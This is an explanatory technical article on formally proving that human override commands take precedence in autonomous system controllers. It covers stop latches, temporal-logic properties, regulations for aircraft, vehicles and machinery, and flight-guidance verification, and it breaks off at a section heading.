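# Formally verifying that human override always takes precedence in autonomous system controllers

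## What does it mean to prove that a human command always wins?

An override is a human command meant to replace or stop what an automated machine is doing. For example, a pilot disconnects the autopilot, a driver brakes against cruise control, or a plant operator presses the emergency stop. The machine then has commands from both the person and the automation, which here means whatever part of the system chooses actions without a person, whether it was programmed or trained. Designers often intend the person's command to win every conflict. Engineers in aviation, road vehicles, industrial plants and robotics have used mathematical proof to check that it does, but they first have to define "wins". The word has at least four meanings, and a machine can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

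### Two commands, one actuator

The arbiter is the component that receives both commands and decides which one reaches the motors, brakes or valves. A typical example is WATonomous' *ackermann_mux*, a small program for a self-driving car. Three sources can send it driving commands: a joystick with priority 200, an automatic planner with priority 100 and a test program with priority 10. In every cycle, the arbiter passes on the latest command from the highest-priority source that has not signalled that it is idle. If the joystick stops sending commands without signalling that it is idle, the car brakes. WATonomous describes the effect in its documentation as "the joystick always overrides the planner".

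The override channel is everything between the person's decision and the machine's response: the lever or button, the wiring, the software and the actuator. The arbiter is one part of this channel, and a proof about it assumes that the other parts work.

### Search and derivation

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model or program satisfies a stated property, such as a human command always overriding the planner, in every case the model allows. Testing can't prove this, because even if the joystick overrides the planner in a hundred trials, it may fail under a coincidence that no tester thought of. The model lists the states the system can be in, the states it can start in, and the steps that lead from one state to another. For example, a traffic light can be modeled as two states, red and green, with a step from each to the other. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues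 (2023) build up from that example to self-driving cars in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*. They also warn that the guarantee applies to the model and not to the physical system.

Model checking, the more automatic of the two main methods, uses a computer to search through all the reachable states of the model. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz applied a model checker called Spin to NASA control software for drones, and they distinguish three outcomes. If the checker searches the whole model without finding a violation, the property holds for the model. If it finds a violation, it prints a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks the property. If it fails to finish the search, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

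A counterexample does not always mean that the design is bad, because the mistake can also lie in the property or the model, as Humphrey and Muñoz point out. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives an example of each. It presents a tool that checks software for programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, motors and burners. One program controls a stairwell light, and an engineer might naturally start with the property that the light is on only if the motion sensor or the manual switch is on. The tool refuted this in two cycles. The property was wrong because it ignored a timer that is meant to keep the light on after the person has walked past. Another program, from a textbook, keeps a motor from running forwards and backwards at once. An earlier analysis had produced a counterexample to it, but the model in that analysis used a signal's value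 from the previous cycle, where the real controller uses the new one. The program is safe when the model uses the new value.

Exhaustive search gets harder as a model grows. Every extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, and a single 16-bit speed value multiplies it by 65,536. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, lists this "state space explosion" among the obvious overheads of model checking. Theorem proving avoids enumerating the states. An engineer derives the property from the model's definition in logical steps, and a computer checks each step. Such a proof can cover infinitely many states, such as every possible speed and distance. Luckcuck cites a proof that a ground rover keeps clear of obstacles, in which the software carried out 85% of the steps automatically. However, he thinks the method takes longer to learn and its results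 are harder to explain to people without the mathematics.

### Statements about time

Properties of an override concern sequences of events: first the person presses, then the machine stops, then it stays stopped. Temporal logic is a notation for such statements, and Amir Pnueli introduced it as a language for specifying programs in 1977. Time runs in discrete steps, which for a controller are its cycles. Besides the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), the notation has four operators:

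- ○p, "next p": p holds at the next step.
- □p, "always p": p holds now and at every later step.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the motor running while someone is pressing stop. A finite recording of the machine is enough to show a violation. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as the machine stopping. It can't be refuted this way, because a machine that has kept running for ten hours after someone pressed stop might still stop in the eleventh. People who install stop buttons want a deadline, and adding one turns the liveness property into a safety property, because a recording of the machine still running at the deadline shows a violation.

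### Four readings of "the override wins"

The example specified here is a stop command. In each cycle, *stop* is true if the person is pressing stop, and *out* is the command the arbiter passes to the actuator. *Held* is true while the override is in force, and *release* is true when a person lifts it. *Auto* is true while the automation's commands reach the actuator, *resume* is true when a person hands control back to the automation, and *halted* is true when the machine is stationary.

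| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Same-cycle precedence | □(stop → out = halt) | Whenever the person presses stop, the halt command reaches the actuator in that cycle. |
| Persistence | □(stop → ((held U release) ∨ □held)) | Once in force, the override stays in force until a person releases it. |
| No self-resumption | □((¬auto ∧ ○auto) → ○resume) | The automation regains the actuator only in a cycle in which a person hands it back. |
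| Bounded response | □(stop → (halted ∨ ○halted ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏhalted)) | The machine itself is at a standstill within k cycles. |

When a person takes the controls instead of just stopping the machine, "out = halt" becomes "out = the person's command", and the rest changes accordingly.

A priority list can provide same-cycle precedence. ROS, a common software framework for robots, has an arbiter package called twist_mux. In its example configuration, the joystick has priority 100 and automatic navigation has priority 10, so a joystick command overrides a navigation command that is active at the same moment. Each source also has a half-second timeout, and if no joystick message arrives in that time, the arbiter selects another source. If somebody steers the robot away from a staircase and then loses the radio link, the navigation software is driving again half a second later. Persistence has failed,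 even though the arbiter followed its priority rule throughout. To prevent this, the package offers a separate "pause" lock that has no timeout and blocks navigation but not the joystick. The engineer has to know that the priority list alone does not provide persistence.

Persistence is easier to achieve with a switch that stays down. *AVD* (Chandra, Thareja and George, 2026) specifies that the emergency button for a remotely driven wheelchair latches until someone physically releases it. The second half of the persistence formula, □held, covers the case where nobody ever releases the button. Without it, "held until release" would be false in that case, and a machine that correctly stood still forever would count as violating the requirement.

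The emergency-stop standard from ISO (2015), the international standards body, separates releasing an override from restarting the automation. The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. WATonomous' car arbiter combines the two steps. When the driver lets go of the joystick's enabling trigger, the joystick signals that it is idle and the planner can take over at once. Whether that violates no self-resumption depends on whether the engineer accepts letting go of the trigger as a command to resume, given that a driver might let go because they have finished or because they have fainted.

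Some designs deliberately give up this property. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a boat controller that mixes the operator's joystick input with automatic steering, using a factor that runs from 0 (fully automatic) to 1 (manual override). If the signal drops out during the transition, the boat reverts to full autonomy. That may well be the better choice for a vessel under way, since leaving it unsteered is no safer than letting it steer itself. But it is self-resumption, and the mixing also alters the operator's command before it reaches the actuator. Chandra and colleagues chose the opposite for their wheelchair, whose motion stays blocked after a lost link until the remote operator has opened a new session, released a hold-to-run control and gripped it again.

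Bounded response is the only one of the four that concerns the machine's motion as well as its commands. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write the textbook response pattern as □(p → ◇q), which has no deadline and is therefore a liveness property. Engineers who need a deadline set it as a number of cycles, k. Chandra and colleagues specify that the wheelchair's drive goes to neutral 500 milliseconds after the last valid message and that its brake engages at 1,500 milliseconds. Since a signal arrives every 100 milliseconds, k is 5 for the drive and 15 for the brake. These are design figures for a lost link, and nobody has proved that the wheelchair meets them.

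The tool by Dantas and colleagues checks a deadline with a counter that goes up by one each cycle that the trigger is on and the response is missing, and otherwise resets to zero. If the trigger is the button itself, a quick tap isn't enough, because the count resets when the button is released and a machine that never stops passes the check. The trigger must therefore be a signal that stays on after the button is released. Even a correctly checked deadline can be too long, because by then the machine may have left the recoverable states, meaning those from which the fallback action can still keep the system safe.

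### A stop latch that fails, and one that passes

One bit of memory is enough to show how such a proof goes. A stop latch L is 1 while the machine must stand still and 0 while it may run. Two signals change it: *stop*, from a button, and *start*, which may come from a person or from the automation. In each cycle the controller reads both signals, computes the new value L′, and lets the motor run only if L′ is 0. A programmer might write:

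L′ = (L or stop) and not start

It reads sensibly. The machine stands still if it was standing still or if somebody has pressed stop, unless there is a start command. Another programmer might use the same three signals in a different arrangement:

L′ = stop or (L and not start)

The property to check is same-cycle precedence, which for this machine is □(stop → L′). This means that whenever *stop* is 1, the latch's new value is 1. Three one-bit signals give eight cases to check.

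| L | stop | start | (L or stop) and not start | stop or (L and not start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1** |

The two rules differ only when *stop* and *start* are both 1. In that case, the start command wins under one rule and the stop command wins under the other, so the names "start-dominant" and "stop-dominant" fit.

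The counterexample to the start-dominant latch is one cycle long. The machine is running, so L = 0. The person presses stop in the same cycle that a start command arrives. The controller computes (0 or 1) and not 1, which is 0, so the machine keeps running. The bottom row of the table shows a worse case, where the machine has already stopped and a start command sets the machine moving while the person is still pressing stop.

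To prove that *stop* always wins in the stop-dominant latch, suppose *stop* is 1. Then L′ = 1 or (L and not start), which is 1 whatever the values of L and *start*. The result therefore holds in every cycle, as "always" requires, regardless of what happened before or who sent the start command.

Filling in the table is a small example of model checking, and the algebra is a small example of theorem proving. Each further signal would double the length of the table but leave the algebra unchanged. The proof is also easier than some, because checking a single cycle establishes the property from any state. Dantas and colleagues proved 127 benchmark programs safe, and each proof succeeded because one cycle preserves the property. For properties that depend on a longer history, their tool needed additional facts from the user.

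Both latches are standard parts in industrial programming. CODESYS, a programming environment for industrial controllers, documents the set-dominant latch in *SR (FB)* and the reset-dominant latch in *RS (FB)*. With *stop* on the set input and *start* on the reset input, the set-dominant latch passes and the reset-dominant latch fails. The right choice flips if the bit stores "running" instead of "stopped", which is why Autonomy Logic's manual page *Bistable Function Blocks* recommends the reset-dominant block for a motor whose stop command must always override its start command.

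A programmer can easily pick the wrong latch. The usage example in Rockwell Automation's *SR* is a set-dominant bit that a start command sets in automatic mode and a stop command resets. If the bit runs a motor and both commands arrive together, the start command takes precedence. The example is presumably there to show the syntax, and in the companion page, Rockwell Automation's *RS*, a stop or an alarm overrides a start. But a programmer who copied the set-dominant example for a motor would build the failing latch.

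In ladder diagrams, the graphical notation that Dantas and colleagues check, the order of two lines can determine whether a latch is start-dominant or stop-dominant. When two lines write to the same bit in one cycle, the later line determines its value. If the line that sets L on *stop* is above the line that clears it on *start*, the latch is start-dominant. Swapping the lines makes it stop-dominant. The stairwell light has this kind of conflict. One press of the manual switch both sets and clears its bit, so the switch never turns the light on.

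The stop-dominant latch has same-cycle precedence, but it lacks persistence. Suppose the automation sends *start* in every cycle. The person presses stop and the machine halts. The person lifts the finger, and now *stop* is 0 and *start* is 1, so L′ = 0 or (1 and 0) = 0, and the machine moves off. A signal from the automation has released the override. The repair is to give the person separate signals, *release* and *resume*, that the automation cannot send, and to add a second bit R that is 1 while the automation may drive the motor:

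L′ = stop or (L and not release)

R′ = (R or resume) and not L′

Pressing stop sets L′ to 1 and therefore R′ to 0, which gives same-cycle precedence. Once L is 1, it can return to 0 only in a cycle with *release*, which gives persistence. R can go from 0 to 1 only in a cycle with *resume*, so the automation cannot resume by itself. The rule for R has the same form as the latch that failed, but it is correct here because R stores "running".

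Even with this design, if the resume button jams in the pressed position, every release starts the machine. The older edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO (1996), required that no start command take effect until someone has reset the stop, so a strict engineer would make the controller respond only to a new press of *resume* after the release. The formulas for L and R also do not cover bounded response. Proving that the machine stands still within k cycles requires a model of the motor, the load and the brake.

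### What the automation may do inside the proof

In the latch proof, *start* was a free input, meaning that it could take any value at any time and the model did not represent what causes it. Dantas and colleagues treat program inputs the same way. Each input receives an arbitrary value in every cycle, "so a proof covers every input sequence". When it is unclear whether a variable is an input, their tool treats it as one if the program reads it but never writes it, which can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a violation.

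Free inputs make these proofs attractive for complicated automation. The algebra is the same whether the start command comes from a timer, a route planner, a neural network, a broken relay or an intruder, so the engineer does not have to understand or predict the automation. No sequence of start commands can defeat the stop-dominant latch, however capable the automation is. The proof assumes that the automation can affect the controller only through *start*. If it can write to L directly, or restart the controller with a different program, then the model was wrong and the proof does not apply.

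A checker with free inputs will report coincidences that the hardware may rule out, and an engineer can exclude them by adding an assumption. For example, an engineer might assume that *stop* and *start* never arrive together, perhaps because one physical switch produces both. The start-dominant latch passes under that assumption. The proof is sound, but it applies to the real controller only if the assumption about the switch is true.

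The formula can include assumptions about the human signal. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the example of a robot that must drive to its parking place whenever it receives a parking signal, while also visiting another region again and again. Their formula requires this behavior only if the signal is absent infinitely often. If the signal stays on permanently, the formula is true no matter what the robot does.

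### When nobody presses stop

That last oddity is a case of vacuous truth. "If stop is pressed, the machine stops" is true of every run in which nobody presses stop. For example, the start-dominant latch is faulty, but if the model's author forgot to connect the button, *stop* is 0 in every cycle. The checker then searches all reachable states and finds no violation, just as it would for a correct latch, because *stop* is never 1 in any of them.

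*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic detection of vacuous properties to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues, and a general definition to Kupferman and Vardi in 2003, under which a formula holds vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result. Vacuity checks have since become a standard step in commercial model checkers. Dantas and colleagues use a version that takes each property of the form "if p then q" and runs an extra search for a reachable state in which p is true. It found two vacuous properties out of 207. One concerned a fault latch that the program never reached, and the other concerned a second pump that never ran.

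For a stop latch, the check is whether a state with *stop* equal to 1 is reachable. When *stop* is a free input, such a state exists in the first cycle, so the property passes. The check will therefore catch a button that the modeller left out, but not one that people never press. They may not have noticed the danger, or the automation may have given them no reason to suspect any. The model includes neither reason, because a free input has no causes. The proof covers a run in which a person presses stop at every dangerous moment and a run in which nobody ever does, and □(stop → L′) is true in both. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to model the person and whatever the person's decision depends on.

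## Do rules and designs really put the human first?

A proof of precedence shows that a machine obeys a ranking of commands, but not that the ranking is right. For most machines, regulators and standards bodies have already chosen the ranking, and an engineer can derive the property to prove from their texts. Human priority in these texts comes with more conditions than one might expect, and some designers have deliberately ranked an automatic command above a human one.

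### Machines that are safe when they stop

Factory emergency stops come closest to absolute priority. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. Its one limit is that the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as one that frees a trapped person or puts out a fire. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, adds that a stop command must override the related start command, as it does in a stop-dominant latch.

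Even here, the person does not choose how the machine stops. IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0: the controller cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1: the controller keeps the power on to brake the machine, then cuts it.
- Category 2: the machine stops and the power stays on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them after a risk assessment. A heavy spindle can coast for a long time without power, so braking it with its own motor may stop it sooner. If an engineer formalized precedence as "the power is off in the same cycle that someone presses stop", a correct category 1 machine would fail the check because it keeps the power on while braking.

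### Pilots against autopilots

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and the US rule for autopilots on large airplanes takes a different approach. Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 25.1329 (*Flight guidance system*), requires a quick-disengagement control on each pilot's control wheel and, for automatic thrust, on the thrust levers. The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. The rule does not assume that the override will always work, since it also requires manufacturers to assess what happens if the autopilot fails to disengage on command.

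The airliner rule requires that it be harmless for the pilot to push against the autopilot, not that the pilot's force overcome the autopilot's. These properties differ because an autopilot could let the pilot push the nose down while moving the tail trim the other way, which would leave the airplane badly out of trim when the pilot lets go. The rule for large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024), does require that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot. For an airliner, same-cycle precedence is a fair reading of the requirement for a disengagement control, while the clause on force requires a property of the airplane's motion.

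The airliner rule took this form in 2006, when amendments added autopilot override and speed protection together, according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006). The speed protection keeps the autopilot from guiding the airplane to an unsafe speed, but it does not limit the pilot.

### Drivers against driving systems

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for many countries in and outside Europe. Its Regulation 79, on steering equipment, requires that the driver be able to override assisted steering at any time by a deliberate action. Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. The original version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), allows the system to stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority. It limits the steering effort needed to override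 to 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight.

Under the regulation, whether the system resumes by itself after an override depends on the pedal. If the driver brakes harder than the system was braking, the system may not resume until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver accelerates beyond what the system was doing, the system must take back speed control by itself afterwards. This seems sensible, because a driver who brakes has probably seen a reason to, while one who speeds up to pass a truck may still want the assistance.

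Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Here the system does all the driving, and the driver may use the car's screens for other things. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives the driver the possibility to override the system "at any time", but the clauses are less generous:

- Steering overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration. The threshold varies with whether the driver is attentive, which the system judges from gaze and head movement.
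- Braking overrides it only if the driver brakes harder than the system does, or holds the car at a standstill.
- Accelerating may override it, but the manufacturer does not have to allow this.
- The system may reduce or suppress any of these inputs if it has detected that the input itself creates an imminent risk of collision. "Imminent" means that braking at less than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, could not avoid the collision.
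- During an emergency maneuver, the system may delay its own deactivation until the risk has gone.

The regulations probably differ because a driver under Regulation 171 is watching the road and remains responsible, whereas a driver under Regulation 157 may look up from a screen and grab the wheel in alarm. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction to Regulation 157, according to *UN R157* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. That would remove one mismatch but leave another, because the system may also delay deactivation. The amendments that GlobalAutoRegs lists for a March 2027 vote concern approvals and safety management.

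Newer rules also cover cars that may have no driver. The UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force in December. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish systems that rely on a "fallback user" from those that do not. In a car without a fallback user, there may be nobody at the controls to override the system.

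### Learned controllers in European law

Two EU laws set requirements for machines with trained controllers, but neither set applied yet in December 2026. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. A corrigendum moved the date it starts to apply from 14 to 20 January 2027, according to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions. The regulation keeps the old requirement that stop controls have priority over start controls. It adds that a controller with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. "Correct" is weaker than "override" because it could mean either a command that takes precedence in the same cycle or an adjustment that a technician makes between shifts.

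It is also unclear which machines these requirements cover. The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behavior, so manufacturers can argue about whether a neural network counts if its training ended before the machine was sold. The answer matters because, according to a summary from the European Parliament, a third party must assess safety components with self-evolving, machine-learned behavior.

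Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing any high-risk AI system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no deadline for the halt and leaves the designer to define a safe state.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as the National Law Review reported, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also gives the 2028 date. The act's full title, quoted in the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026),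 shows that it also amends the Machinery Regulation.

### Automatic commands that outrank the person

In normal operation, the flight computers on Airbus fly-by-wire airliners keep the airplane within about 2.5 g and 67 degrees of bank, and below the angle at which the wing stalls, wherever the pilot holds the stick. Airbus set these limits so that pilots can respond quickly. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the airplane can safely manage, without having to feel for the stall. On the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near the limits, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed them. The Airbus limits also depend on working sensors. After certain failures, the computers switch to control laws with fewer protections, which gives the pilot more authority.

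IEEE 603, the standard for safety systems in nuclear power stations, requires a protective action to run to completion once a person or the automation has started it, even if the signal that triggered it goes away. Returning the system to normal takes a deliberate operator action. This is the persistence property applied to the protective action instead of the human override. The standard still lets designers provide for deliberate operator intervention, so it does not lock the operator out.

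A small arbiter called a priority module applies the ranking. A manufacturer's announcement, *Invensys Operations Management introduces Triconex Priority Logic Module* (2011), describes one that takes commands from up to four sources, which can include safety systems, ordinary control systems and manual emergency controls. The highest-priority command drives the device. A patent application, the European Patent Office's *Priority logic module* (2012), describes a module with configurable logic that assigns a priority to each input port. Neither document specifies whether the manual command or the safety system comes first, so someone has to decide that for each plant.

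The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on digital control rooms ranks commands mainly by what they do. A safety-related command that sends a component to its safe state takes priority over every other command, while one that only cancels such a command ranks lower. The guidance also describes a valve in an emergency feedwater line that has to be open in some accidents and closed in others, so its commands can't be ranked without specifying which accident is under way.

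On US Air Force F-16s, the automation can take control from the pilot, and the pilot can take it back. The automatic ground collision avoidance system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when it predicts an imminent crash. The pilot may be disoriented at that point, or unconscious from a hard turn. The system waits until the last moment so that it does not interfere with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick.

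*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory spacecraft whose automation overrode a conscious operator who was trying to break its safety rule. The spacecraft was a platform that carried a laser and turned almost without friction on a cushion of air. The operator used a joystick to try to steer the beam into a ring about 18 feet away, and a safety filter had to keep it out. Ten times a second, the filter predicted where the platform could end up if the operator's command continued for 0.6 seconds and an automatic backup controller then took over for 15 seconds. If every predicted position was safe and the platform ended in a region where the backup could keep it safe indefinitely, the operator's command went through unaltered. Otherwise, the backup controller took over. The beam never entered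 the ring, but the safety guarantee holds only for disturbances up to a fixed size.

In *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) proposed almost the same architecture as the spacecraft experiment, but with the human as the trusted fallback instead of the untrusted source of commands. They wanted cheap autopilots in small airplanes, where full certification costs too much. In their design, a certified monitor watches the autopilot, disconnects it if it steers toward danger, and hands control to the pilot. The architecture works with either ranking and is not a reason to prefer one.

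### Who is more likely to be wrong?

One argument for absolute human priority is that a person can respond to situations the designers did not foresee. An automatic protection responds to the situations its designers listed, through the sensors they chose. A person may see a police officer waving traffic across a lane marking, or smell smoke. The protection can also act on false data, as happened on Qantas Flight 72 and in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Another argument concerns responsibility, because it is hard to hold a driver liable for a movement that the car would not let the driver change.

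But people are often mistaken. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, because a misleading reading led them to think the reactor system held too much water. Part of the core melted. Hook and colleagues report that small aircraft in the US had more than 300 fatal accidents a year from 2001 to 2010, and that loss of control caused over 40% of them. While automatic ground collision avoidance was still going into military service, they projected that it might prevent up to 98% of the military crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. Every precedence property could have held in such crashes, because the aircraft did what the pilot commanded.

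People can also respond too late. When an automated lane-keeping system prompts the driver to take over, it waits at least 10 seconds before starting its own stopping maneuver, except after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 meters in that time. No reasonable ranking of human and automated commands can require the automation to wait for a human command that may arrive after the crash.

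Even a strict rule of human priority lets a car stop itself when the driver is unconscious, because an unconscious driver usually gives no command that conflicts with the automation. This weakens the objection that such a rule fails when drivers are incapacitated. The objection is stronger when a slumped driver's foot is pressing the accelerator, because the arbiter receives the same signal as it would from a driver pressing it deliberately. This problem helps to explain why Regulation 157 makes the steering threshold depend on attentiveness.

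Opponents and supporters of hard limits can both cite a 1985 accident in which a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and dived from 41,000 feet. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice the Airbus limit of 2.5 g, and the airplane landed with a damaged tail. Opponents can argue that 2.5 g might not have been enough to pull out in time. Supporters can answer that a limit on bank might have kept the airplane from rolling over.

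Whether the person should take precedence in a particular state depends on how often the person is right when they and the automation conflict in that state. General accident rates do not measure this, because they mostly count cases in which the two never disagreed. How often the person is right will differ between a stopped press and a car half a second from a collision, so a single ranking of person and automation for all states is hard to defend.

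### A ranking for each state

The texts and designs above fit the following order reasonably well.

| State | Command that should win | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe, and a person presses stop | Stop, over every start and every automatic command | Factory emergency stop |
| The person and the automation both steer, and neither course is about to cause harm | The person's | Supervised driving assistance |
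| The person's command would leave the recoverable states, and working sensors confirm it | The protective command, until the danger has passed | Ground collision avoidance, spacecraft testbed |
| A protective sequence has started that is dangerous to leave half done | The sequence, until it is complete or the operator deliberately intervenes | Reactor protection |
| The sensors behind the protection have failed or disagree | The person's | Airbus control laws after failures |
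| The person gives no command and does not respond | The automation's safe stop, until the person takes over | Automated lane keeping |

For a proof, each exception has to appear in the formula. Let *cmd* be true while the person is giving a command, and *danger* be true while the protection has detected that the command would cause harm. Same-cycle precedence then becomes:

□((cmd ∧ ¬danger) → out = the person's command)

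Under Regulation 157, the system that the driver is trying to override also detects the collision risk that sets *danger*. If a faulty sensor keeps *danger* true for the whole journey, the formula is vacuously true and the driver never wins a conflict. The engineer can limit how long *danger* may stay true, or have a separate verified monitor compute it, but the driver's precedence is still only as reliable as that signal.

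The F-16 handles this more simply by ranking the person twice. The cancel switch comes first, followed by the collision protection, the pilot's ordinary stick movements and the autopilot. A confused pull on the stick cannot override the protection, but a deliberate press of the switch can, even when the protection is acting on false data. This adds a second property, without exceptions: □(cancel → out = the person's command). Airbus crews can get a similar effect only indirectly, by switching off some of the units that supply air data to the flight computers. Regulation 157 does not require such an unconditional command during an emergency maneuver, so a car can comply even if the driver has no way to stop a maneuver triggered by a false alarm.

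## What has been proved about pilots' commands in aircraft?

A pilot who disagrees with the autopilot can disconnect it or give it different instructions, for example by pressing a switch that makes it hold the present altitude instead of climbing. These instructions go to the flight guidance system, which compares the airplane's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and works out how the airplane should pitch and roll. The system shows the result to the pilots as guidance cues and sends it to the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces.

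The system's mode logic determines what the airplane should be doing. A lateral mode might follow a compass heading or a radio beacon, and a vertical mode might climb or hold an altitude. Modes change when a pilot presses a switch or automatically, for example when the airplane nears an altitude the crew has preselected. The mode logic is therefore a kind of arbiter, although it chooses between modes rather than directly between motor commands.

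### From English requirements to formulas

Engineers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, worked with the University of Minnesota and NASA to test whether formal verification could handle a realistic mode logic. Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl presented the work in *Proving the Shalls* (2003), and Miller, Tribble and colleagues expanded it into a journal article with the same title. The "shalls" are requirements written in ordinary English, for example that the system shall select a certain mode when the pilot presses a certain switch.

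The team hand-built an executable model of the behavior that the requirements describe. The model was about 160 pages long, with 41 inputs and 16 small state machines. Their software translated it into the input languages of NuSMV, a model checker, and PVS, a theorem prover. The engineers turned the requirements into formulas themselves, taking a few minutes for most requirements.

Numbers such as altitude made the search too large at first. The engineers therefore replaced each comparison, such as whether the airplane was above the preselected altitude plus a margin, with a free yes-or-no input.

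Each of the 281 requirements fits one of two patterns. The first, □p, requires that p, a condition on a single state, hold in every state. The second relates each state to the next, for example by requiring that if the guidance cues are off, they come on when the pilot engages the autopilot. Both patterns are safety properties, and neither contains a deadline in seconds. After the team corrected the errors, NuSMV verified all 281 requirements in less than an hour on a 2 GHz desktop processor.

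The proofs showed that the requirements agree with the model, but they do not cover flight code. The team made the model typical of a real flight guidance system in size and complexity, though it did not describe a product in service.

### A switch press with conditions attached

One requirement concerned Heading Select, the mode in which the airplane flies a heading that the pilot has chosen. If the mode is off, it shall come on when the pilot presses the heading switch. With *hdg* true while the mode is on, and *press* true in the step in which the switch goes down, the formula is:

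□(¬hdg → ○(press → hdg))

NuSMV found two ways to break it. The airplane has two copies of the system, one for each side of the cockpit. Usually only one copy is active while the other copies its state, and the inactive copy ignored the switch. The active copy could also ignore it if another event arrived in the same step and took priority. The engineers decided that the requirement was wrong and added both conditions:

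□(¬hdg → ○((press ∧ active ∧ ¬higher) → hdg))

They thought the condition about the active side probably had little value, since engineers already understood it. The condition that no higher-priority event arrives matters more here, because it determines whether the pilot's command takes precedence.

Simultaneous events caused a class of errors. The model allowed all 21 inputs that could affect an active side to change in the same step. A pilot might press a switch just as the system captured a navigation source, and some of these combinations put the model into an unsafe state. The team therefore ranked the events and let only the highest-ranked one take effect, except that events that don't interfere with each other, often a change of lateral mode and a change of vertical mode, can still take effect together. The ranking has three branches, the longest with eleven levels.

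If a switch press is outranked by another event in the same step, it is lost unless the engineers made an exception for it. The model registers a press only in the step in which the switch goes from up to down, so holding the switch longer doesn't help. The pilot has to notice that nothing happened and press again. To avoid losing a few events, such as the acquisition of a navigation signal, the engineers let them take effect in the first step in which nothing outranks them. A designer who wanted a similar guarantee for the pilot could add a bit of memory to store the press until the system has dealt with it.

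Miller and colleagues found another ignored switch with the theorem prover PVS while looking for possible sources of mode confusion, in which pilots misjudge what the automation is doing. The flight director switch turns the guidance cues on and off, and the team tried to prove that every press changes the cues unless a higher-ranked event arrives. The proof got stuck on a case in which the airplane was flying too fast, because the model ignores the switch at excessive speed if the cues are already on. Once the team added this exception, PVS completed the proof in under ten seconds.

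Disengaging the autopilot appears in a requirement about the display. If the names of the current modes are showing, they shall go off once the autopilot is disengaged and the cues on both sides are off. Let *names* be true while the mode names are showing, *ap* while the autopilot is engaged, and *left* and *right* while the cues on each side are on:

□(names → ○((active ∧ ¬ap ∧ ¬left ∧ ¬right) → ¬names))

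This formula describes what happens after disengagement, so it would hold even if the pilot's disconnect button did nothing. Proving that the button takes precedence would require a formula like □(disconnect → ¬ap), and the proof would have to include the logic that engages and disengages the autopilot.

### An altitude command that lasts an instant

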